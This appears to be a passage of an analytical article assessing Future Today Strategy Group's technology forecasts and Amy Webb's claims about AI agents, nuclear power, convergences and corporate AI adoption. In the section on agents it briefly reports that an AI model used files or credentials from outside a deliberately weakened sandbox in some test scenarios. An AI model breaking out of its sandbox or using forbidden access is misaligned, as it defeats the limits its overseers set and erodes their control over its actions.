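Developers train these models further, often by rewarding them for completed tasks, but the models are still built on text prediction. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (OpenAI, November 2026) tracks progress in the company's base models by how well they predict unseen text.

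The firm's own examples also rely on language models. In the AI volume, Future Today Strategy Group cites Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, as an early large action model. The summary cites a Microsoft project that started with 76,000 pairs of tasks and plans, but Microsoft's researchers built that system by training an existing language model, Mistral 7B. Robotics supports the firm's claim better, since developers train some robot models on recorded movements, though many also start from a model trained on text and images.

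The firm was right that AI would move from generating text to carrying out tasks, but wrong about the kind of model that would do this. A company buying AI that took the takeaway literally might have waited for a new type of product when a language model could already do the work.

The firm also expects personal large action models to make decisions as a particular person would, after training on that person's messages, purchases, location and health data. The AI volume calls these models "largely theoretical", while the summary says they will manage tasks, negotiate deals, and run on the user's own devices to protect privacy. Today's assistants mostly personalise more simply, by giving a shared model access to saved notes and connected accounts.

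### Agents that set their own goals

The takeaway on agents makes two claims: that they will carry out complex work and that they will set their own goals. The AI volume dates the first to 2025, when agents would "execute complex processes" across workflows. By the end of that year, this was true of some programming work but much less so elsewhere. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2. Webb's firm was early by perhaps a year, which is good for a forecast of this kind.

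Agents do not set their own goals in the usual sense. People assign the task, and the agent chooses the intermediate steps, sometimes including ones nobody wanted. In tests with a deliberately weakened sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). Even then, the agent was using a forbidden method to pursue a goal people had given it. For this claim to come true, companies would have to let agents decide what to pursue, such as which markets to enter, and it is not obvious that many would want to.

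The firm pairs this takeaway with a forecast that agents could automate 80% of coding tasks by 2030. It credits the forecast to MIT's computer science laboratory but doesn't name a publication. The figure now looks cautious for the leading AI companies, where AI already writes most of the code. But the share of code that AI writes differs from the share of tasks it automates. If AI writes 90% of a program and an engineer specifies and reviews every part, AI has arguably automated none of the tasks completely. Adoption is also slower elsewhere. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, though more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The forecast will probably come true in some form, but it can't strictly fail because it is worded as something that "could" happen.

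### Alliances between rivals

The most accurate of the five takeaways was the firm's forecast that the cost of AI would force rival technology companies to share computing power and data. OpenAI, long dependent on Microsoft, agreed in November 2025 to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon. That same month, Microsoft said it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor, and Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft.

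It was also the easiest to foresee. Microsoft, Amazon and Google had all invested in AI developers by 2024, and the AI volume lists those deals. The part about data has less support, because most of the agreements are investments or purchases of computing, which don't require rivals to pool their data.

### Nuclear power for data centres

The takeaway on nuclear power is that technology companies will invest heavily in small modular reactors, which manufacturers would build largely in factories, and will become "major energy producers" through 2030. Two reasonable tests are whether these reactors supply data centres by 2030 and whether technology companies own much generating capacity.

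*Beyond the Hype* (Pendleton and Schuessler, 2026) found American deals for up to 13 gigawatts as of June 2026. At 90% of full output, that would produce about 100 terawatt-hours a year (13 × 8,760 × 0.9 ≈ 102,000 gigawatt-hours). This is about a tenth of the 1,000 terawatt-hours that the International Energy Agency expects the world's data centres to use in 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026). The deals are substantial, so the firm was right about the surge of interest.

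But technology companies have mostly become customers. Long-term purchase agreements account for about 6.9 gigawatts, and some 5.2 of these involve reactors that were already running. In one deal, Meta buys the clean energy credits of an Illinois plant, while the plant's electricity still goes to the regional market. The deal persuaded the owner to keep the plant open but added no new power. Microsoft said in 2024 that it did not intend to own or operate power plants.

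The other 6.1 gigawatts depend mainly on small reactors that developers hope to finish by the mid-2030s. As of June 2026, no such reactor operated at commercial scale in the United States. Google's first project, a 50-megawatt reactor in Tennessee, should start operating in 2030, and Amazon's partners expect only to have started building theirs in Washington state by then. The firm will probably be right about the direction but wrong about the timing and who produces the power.

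Its two accounts of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania also conflict. The AI volume says Microsoft had "reopened" it, while the summary, from the same month, gives 2028 as the expected opening date. Constellation Energy owns the plant, and Microsoft will buy its output. Pendleton and Schuessler give 2027 as the expected restart date.

### The borrowed statistics

Most takeaways in the summary have a large statistic beside them. Several of these statistics are wrong, out of date or too vague to use, and the AI volume also has at least one doubtful figure.

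| Figure in the 2025 edition | Credited source | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Space economy of $1.8 billion by 2035 | World Economic Forum | The Forum's 2024 report with McKinsey gives $1.8 trillion |
| Amazon's commitment of up to $4 billion to Anthropic | None | Amazon had raised it to $8 billion in November 2024 |
| More than 125 billion connected devices by 2030 | None | The research firm IoT Analytics expected about 40 billion in 2024, though definitions vary |
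| Robots' autonomy to rise by more than 60% | Boston Dynamics | No unit, starting point or date |
| OpenAI's o3 model scored 85% on the ARC-AGI reasoning test | None | The test's organisers reported 75.7% or 87.5%, depending on computing power |

The space figure is the worst because it is wrong by a factor of a thousand, presumably through a typing error. According to the next page, companies and space agencies are investing more than $100 billion in the region between the Earth and the Moon, which is over fifty times the supposed size of the whole space economy. An editor comparing the two pages should have noticed. The errors weaken the firm's claim to rigour, though they don't refute the takeaways beside them, and executives who copy the figures into their own presentations will spread the mistakes.

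### Claimed successes

Future Today Strategy Group's favourite example of an early signal is Microsoft's job advertisements for nuclear engineers, which the firm says it noticed in 2021. It writes that the reason for the hiring "wasn't clear" at the time but became obvious once ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The firm told the story again in a blog post in October 2026.

The firm says it did not know what this signal meant, so it did not make a forecast. Spotting the signal in 2021 would still have been impressive, since *Microsoft's bold move* (Walia, 2023) described a similar advertisement as surprising two years later. ChatGPT may not be the reason for the hiring. In July 2021 Microsoft promised to match all its electricity use with carbon-free power at all hours by 2030, which is a good reason to hire nuclear experts even without an AI boom.

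Synthetic media, meaning AI-generated sound, images and video, is a stronger case. The 2019 edition covered cloned voices and fake video, and correctly warned that they could deceive people and would become more of a problem. The warning was not especially early, because the firm's examples included a fake video of Barack Obama from 2017 and one of Donald Trump that a Belgian party published in 2018. It was still useful to executives who had not heard of the technology.

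Other forecasts have failed. In 2017 Webb forecast that smartphones would be gone in ten years. Manufacturers shipped more than 1.2 billion of them in 2025, and nothing suggests that they will disappear by 2027.

A few good examples are weak evidence of accuracy when the firm can choose them from hundreds of trends. If a report has 600 trends and each has only a 1% chance of looking prescient later, six will on average. Measuring accuracy also requires counting the forecasts that have come due and failed. FTSG has not published such a count, and it would be hard for anyone else to compile because most entries have no date or threshold and many return year after year.

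Numerical forecasts are much easier to score. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but nearly everyone else expected too little.

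FTSG's takeaways contain too few of the firm's own numbers to be included in this comparison. But its general message in 2025 was that AI would change business very quickly, and Todd's results suggest this was more accurate than the more cautious views of many skilled forecasters. An executive who believed FTSG might have prepared better than one who relied on the superforecasters, but would not have learned how much to spend or when.

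### Reception

The firm claimed that its reports had 7.5 million cumulative views by 2019, or roughly 650,000 per edition, though a view doesn't necessarily mean that anyone read much. Future Today Strategy Group says its reports met with "widespread acclaim". The SXSW talks were popular enough that in 2023 people queued for more than three and a half hours, in a line that covered two floors and a fire escape, according to Mediaweek's *From AI to Deep Fakes*.

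Press coverage has mostly relayed Webb's message. AI Business' *SXSW ’23* called her a well-respected futurist and reported her view that AI was now on the path to general intelligence. Neither the BBC nor Dealerscope asked how she had arrived at her odds or how earlier forecasts had turned out. Forecasters and futures scholars seem to have published little criticism. This may be because the reports contain little they can score, and it should not be taken as approval.

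The firm defends its trends as inputs to planning. In the 2019 edition, Webb told readers to focus on "connections, not predictions", and the firm presents the 2025 AI volume as a way for leaders to find direction rather than foresee the future. Palatucci advises readers to decide why they are reading, choose up to three volumes and take what they need from the report. Used this way, the report can help planners even if many entries prove wrong, because they mainly need to hear about things they would otherwise have missed.

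This is a good defence of entries that only describe a development, but it would not have helped a publisher that rebuilt its website for voice search in 2019 because it expected the promised windfall.

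## The 2026 Convergence Outlook and Webb's claims about AI in business

The Tech Trends Report ended in March 2026, when its nineteenth edition was due. At SXSW that month, Webb wore a Grim Reaper's cloak and held a funeral for the report. She gave a eulogy instead of the usual launch the audience expected, according to House of Communication's *Connection in the Age of Emotional Outsourcing* (2026).

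In an interview soon afterwards, Masters of Scale's *Trends are not enough*, Webb said the world now changes so fast that a static report is out of date when it is published. She also said trends mean little without the economics, politics and behaviour around them. Location services built into phones and social networks outlasted the badges and check-ins that many people thought were the trend when location apps such as Foursquare appeared.

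The replacement, the Convergence Outlook, is free to anyone who fills in a form. It is still a static report of more than 300 pages, so Webb's complaint about the old format applies to it too. It may age more slowly, though, because it covers ten broad changes instead of hundreds of narrow ones. *How to Use the Convergence Outlook in Your Next Strategy Session* (Saggese, 2026) gives a more convincing reason for the change. Saggese, a consultant at the firm, writes that most leaders took a few talking points from trend reports and found it almost impossible to turn the rest into strategy.

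In her opening letter in Future Today Strategy Group's *Convergence Outlook*, Webb describes the decision to retire the firm's free report as "creative destruction", the economist Joseph Schumpeter's term for new products and companies displacing old ones. She urges other leaders to dismantle what made them successful before the market does. Retiring the report is a mild example, since the firm kept the consulting business that the report promoted.

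### What counts as a convergence

FTSG defines a convergence as several trends, forces and uncertainties that interact to produce an effect greater than the sum of their separate effects, and often different in kind. It gives four marks of one:

- It changes whole systems and crosses several domains.
- It creates something new, which seems inconceivable until it suddenly becomes inevitable.
- It redistributes power and value.
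- It is hard to reverse, because the systems involved reinforce one another.

According to *Convergence Outlook 2026* from Future Today Strategy Group (FTSG), analysts group interacting forces into candidate convergences and test each against different conditions, time horizons and ways of failing. The list of convergences has not been very stable. In *The 5 convergences that will redefine business*, which FTSG wrote and *Fortune* labels as paid content, Webb named five convergences "already in motion", apparently in late 2025. Two of them, AI-native devices and programmable matter, have no chapter of their own in the Outlook. The idea of convergence isn't new, and the consultancy PwC points out in *When Amara's Law meets horizon X* that it published on the subject in 2021.

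When many convergences happen together, FTSG calls the period a convergence cycle, and it believes one has now begun. It lists seven conditions that make a cycle possible. The late 1990s, one of its own historical examples, meet most of them:

| Condition | Did it hold in the late 1990s? |
|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies reach operational scale together | Yes: about half of American households had a computer by 2000 |
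| The cost of building and testing falls sharply | Partly: a website cost less than a shop, but cheap rented servers came later |
| The existing order loses legitimacy | Doubtful: governments were still extending the American-led trading system |
| Industry boundaries are porous | Yes: a 1996 law let American telephone and cable companies enter each other's markets |
| Economic systems are slow to reorganise | Yes, but this is true of most periods |
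| Capital concentrates rapidly in new sectors | Yes: the Nasdaq index rose 86% in 1999 |
| Energy capacity rises to meet demand | Yes: power supply did not hold the internet back |

An attentive observer could have seen most of this by 1999. But the list has no thresholds, such as how far costs must fall, and no minimum number of conditions. The four marks are even harder to apply in advance. The Nasdaq lost 78% of its value between March 2000 and October 2002, and Amazon's shares fell more than 90%. An investor in 2002 could reasonably have thought the shift of power and value had reversed.

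The conditions could also hold in decades without a cycle. FTSG names three past cycles, in the industrial revolution, after the Second World War and in the late 1990s, or about 12% of 25 decades. Suppose the conditions hold in every decade with a cycle and in 30% of the others. The chance of a cycle when they hold would be 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.88 × 0.30), or about 31%. The 30% is only an illustration. FTSG would need a real figure to recognise a cycle beforehand, but it describes only periods in which it thinks one occurred.

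Webb cites Schibsted, the Norwegian media group, as an example of a company that did anticipate the changes of the 1990s. But foreseeing a change doesn't guarantee a profit from it. The American newspaper company Knight Ridder launched Viewtron, an electronic news service, in 1983, lost about $50 million on it and closed it three years later.

### Compute shock

The firm uses the term "compute shock" for demand for AI outpacing the supply of equipment it needs. In a second podcast interview, Masters of Scale's *The deep AI shifts that will reshape our lives*, Webb lists specialised chips, memory, electricity and cooling among the constraints. The scarcest item sets the limit, so a company with a warehouse full of chips and no grid connection can't use them. Webb thinks people talk too much about data centres and too little about the power lines leading to them. She also thinks fears about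 water are somewhat overblown because other cooling methods exist.

Webb calls power "a binding constraint", and she seems to be right. According to Asianet Newsable's report on the International Energy Agency's November 2026 outlook, delays in grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment limit the growth of data centres. But this weakens the firm's claim that a convergence cycle has begun, because one of its seven conditions for such a cycle is that power systems can support rapid expansion "without immediate constraint".

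Webb also forecasts that China will overtake the United States within ten years, because it is building infrastructure while American companies pay for the research.

### AI as a gatekeeper to purchases

A search engine sends people to other websites, which earn money from advertising and sales commissions. An AI assistant that answers the question and completes the purchase removes the need for those visits and gives the company running it influence over which sellers customers see. In the paid piece, Webb expects people to ask an AI which blender to buy, and "it will sell you one", with no ads, affiliates or click-throughs. She warns that this referral economy could disappear overnight, and that OpenAI, which loses money, may replace the profitable Google as the gatekeeper.

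The mechanism is plausible, but the part about ads already looks wrong, because OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in early 2026. Webb's favourite evidence is that her father-in-law, in his eighties, has stopped using Google on his Google phone and asks ChatGPT instead. But Google may keep its position through its Gemini app. Its parent company, Alphabet, said in October 2026 that the app had more than a billion monthly users, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says*.

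### Labour supplied by machines

Webb argues that robots and AI agents will offer "unlimited labor", and that the important question is who will own them. She bases this prediction on cost, telling Masters of Scale that automation starts out more expensive than human labour but that the relation "always inverts", until the machine's cost is zero or even negative relative to a person's. Software does seem to be getting cheaper. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year.

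However, labour that depends on scarce chips and electricity is not unlimited, so this convergence conflicts with compute shock, at least for some years. The evidence for robots is also weaker. The paid piece quotes Elon Musk as saying that Tesla's Optimus robots will reach five times a person's yearly productivity. It doesn't mention that people remotely operated Optimus robots at a Tesla showcase in 2024, although FTSG had discussed this in its own blog post "The Autonomy Illusion".

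### Emotional outsourcing

"Emotional outsourcing" means turning to chatbots for reassurance, validation and company. Webb attributes it to a shortage of health workers, the cost of care and growing isolation, which make an always-available assistant attractive. The danger is that companies design these products to hold people's attention. She describes asking a chatbot which glasses would suit her. It told her that her heavy frames made her look overly academic, and for a moment she felt self-conscious. She thinks many small moments like this wear down people's judgement.

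Her main statistic has weaker support. She says that 30% to 50% of Americans have used ChatGPT for mental health, which would make a language model the country's largest provider of such care. The upper figure resembles one from a 2025 survey by Rousmaniere and colleagues, in which 49% of respondents had used language models for support. But the survey included only people who had a mental health condition and already used these models, so the result doesn't apply to Americans in general.

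Rudden, who runs an AI company, attended Webb's SXSW talk and mostly admired it. In *Convergence is Not the Hard Part*, however, Rudden objects that a lonely teenager with an AI boyfriend is a sign of failing social support, not a technology story. Webb also starts from missing care, so they disagree less than this objection suggests. Rudden's stronger point is that parents who worry about the rent have little capacity to practise creative destruction, so advice addressed to executives does not reach the people most affected.

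### From a scenario to a decision

Webb's talk included scenarios for 2031, which Rudden summarises as "end-stage capitalism" and a "contribution credit economy". The Outlook pairs its scenarios with "no-regrets moves" and with actions to pause, accelerate or reframe. Saggese suggests that a leadership team take one convergence, check its existing plans against the key uncertainties, and ask where it is exposed if one of those uncertainties turns out badly.

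A company that makes blenders could apply this to the gatekeeper convergence. In one scenario, AI assistants choose most people's appliances by 2031. In the other, people still compare products themselves. Suppose the company spends $1 million to put accurate product data online in a form AI can read, and this brings in $3 million in the first scenario and $1.5 million in the second. This is a no-regrets move because it brings in more than it costs in both scenarios. The company might also pause long advertising contracts and accelerate direct sales to existing customers.

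Moving the whole marketing budget to AI assistants is different. If the move gains $6 million in the first scenario and loses $8 million in the second, its expected profit is positive only when the first has a probability above 8/14, or about 57%. Saggese's questions would help the team notice that the move is a bet, but they don't cover how likely the first scenario must be to justify it.

### Is the economy detaching from employment?

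The Outlook claims that "the economy is detaching from employment", as machines replace routine work and income moves to their owners. The loss of work and the shift in income are separate claims. Labour's share of income is wH/Y, where w is hourly pay, H is hours worked and Y is total income. This equals hourly pay divided by income per hour worked, so the share can fall without anyone losing a job if pay grows more slowly than income per hour.

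The claim about income has some support. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of American gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (December 2026). That put 2026 on course to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929. AI may have contributed, but the share had been slowly falling for decades before ChatGPT.

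The claim about employment has much less support. If machines were replacing workers on a large scale while output grew, output per hour should be rising unusually fast. It rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (November 2026), which is at the low end of its range over the past two years and close to the average since the 1940s. Cuts for which employers cited AI made up only 4.5% of American job losses, according to an Oxford Economics analysis reported in *Why the AI economy is like a bad dating app* (Lichtenberg, *Fortune*, 2026).

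That analysis dates from January, and layoff figures don't include jobs that companies decided not to create. Employers can also exaggerate AI's role. The investor Marc Andreessen called AI a "silver bullet excuse" for cuts that he attributed to overhiring in the pandemic. The Outlook's claim could still come true as AI improves, but it was too early to present it as already true.

### Pilots that never scale

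Webb's account of corporate AI in August 2026 fits these figures better than the Outlook does. She told Lichtenberg that executives were stuck in "pilot purgatory", with plenty of new output but little idea what to do with it. One client had run 14 or 15 pilots since January, and none had scaled. Teams often leave out the legal and IT departments, so each pilot starts from zero. She said AI makes production cheap but everything else in a company much more expensive.

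Checking is one such expense. Suppose a task takes a person t hours, checking one AI attempt takes v hours, and a share p of attempts is usable. A company that keeps trying until one works spends v/p hours on checking, on average, so even free AI saves time only when v is less than pt. For a ten-hour task and a 40% success rate, roughly Claude Fable 5.2's on the Remote Labor Index, each check must take less than four hours. Better models raise p, which eases the problem unless people respond by producing more work for others to check.

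The surveys partly support her. Bain & Company surveyed 951 companies and found that nearly 40% of those that measured their savings from AI had saved less than 10%, against targets of 11% to 20%. Yet 90% of the companies surveyed were increasing their AI budgets. Lichtenberg presents these results as confirming Webb's pattern, but about 60% of the companies that measured their savings had saved at least 10%. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported that AI had some effect on operating profit, a share that had not grown.

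Webb said she could count on one hand the companies that had found a sustainable way to experiment. She speaks with 100 to 150 chief executives each year, so five companies would be 3% to 5% of the total. Her standard is stricter than McKinsey's, which counts any effect on profit, but the gap between her figure and McKinsey's suggests that her description is too bleak for companies in general.

In October, Webb told a *Fortune* conference that the largest American companies were "pretty late to the party" and were spending enormous sums on pilots without a strategy. *Top futurist Amy Webb sees Fortune 500 firms suffering from 'learned helplessness'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also reports her complaint that some executives let outside suppliers build important technology and then get stuck with those suppliers. She advised companies to be flexible instead of aiming to be "AI native".

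At the same event, Michelle Kwon, chief operating officer of the AI video company Runway, gave a contrasting example. She said that all of Runway's staff write code and had built about 215 apps for internal use since earlier in the year. One employee built an advertising agent in a few weeks. The agent raised the company's ad output by more than 1,000%, though from a very small base, and Runway decided to release it to the public.

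Kwon's figures measure output, not profit, and a nine-year-old AI company has fewer old systems and approvals to work around than a bank. Webb also praised Runway for having a clear vision, so she would probably see the company as support for her view. Still, the advertising agent is some evidence that a small experiment can succeed without a detailed plan. Rudden also recommends many small, safe-to-fail experiments over five-year AI roadmaps. A sensible compromise would be to run pilots freely but decide beforehand who will adopt a successful one and pay for it.

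### A technology that develops over decades

In November Webb told a Deutsche Bank webinar that AI was still at the beginning of a shift that could take decades, according to MacroBusiness's *The future of AI*. She noted that earlier enthusiasm, such as the boom in expert systems in the 1980s, had ended in disappointment while the technology kept developing. She often compares AI to electricity, which people stopped noticing once it powered everything else.

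The comparison with electrification fits the adoption of AI well. American factories took about forty years to reorganise around electric motors, and the large productivity gains came only in the 1920s. It fits the technology less well, because AI's abilities now change greatly within a year and AI can do part of the work of reorganising a company. The comparison also seems at odds with Webb's remark about lateness. If the shift takes decades, a company that starts two years late may lose little and can buy better tools for less. Her advice to build flexibility makes sense whether the shift is fast or slow.

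### FTSG's interest in the diagnosis

Webb talks with 100 to 150 chief executives a year, which is access few researchers have. These conversations probably make her a good source on what goes wrong inside large companies, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens. Executives with a working AI strategy have less reason to call a foresight consultant, and she doesn't ask every executive the same questions, as she would in a survey.

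Webb's firm, Future Today Strategy Group, also sells the planning that she says companies lack. Its *Stress Test*, a review of a company's annual plan for up to six decision-makers, starts at $126,000. According to the firm, most large organisations settle their plans by September and commit their budgets by November, so Webb's warnings in August and October came when such a review would be easiest to sell. The timing may be a coincidence, since she makes similar points all year.

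FTSG says its advice is independent because it doesn't sell the technology or staff the projects that follow. This removes a conflict of interest, since a firm paid to install AI has a reason to recommend more of it. But FTSG still gains when executives believe their plans are weak. Bain and McKinsey have a similar interest in finding that companies get too little from AI, so their surveys are not fully independent checks on Webb's claims, although they draw on far more companies.
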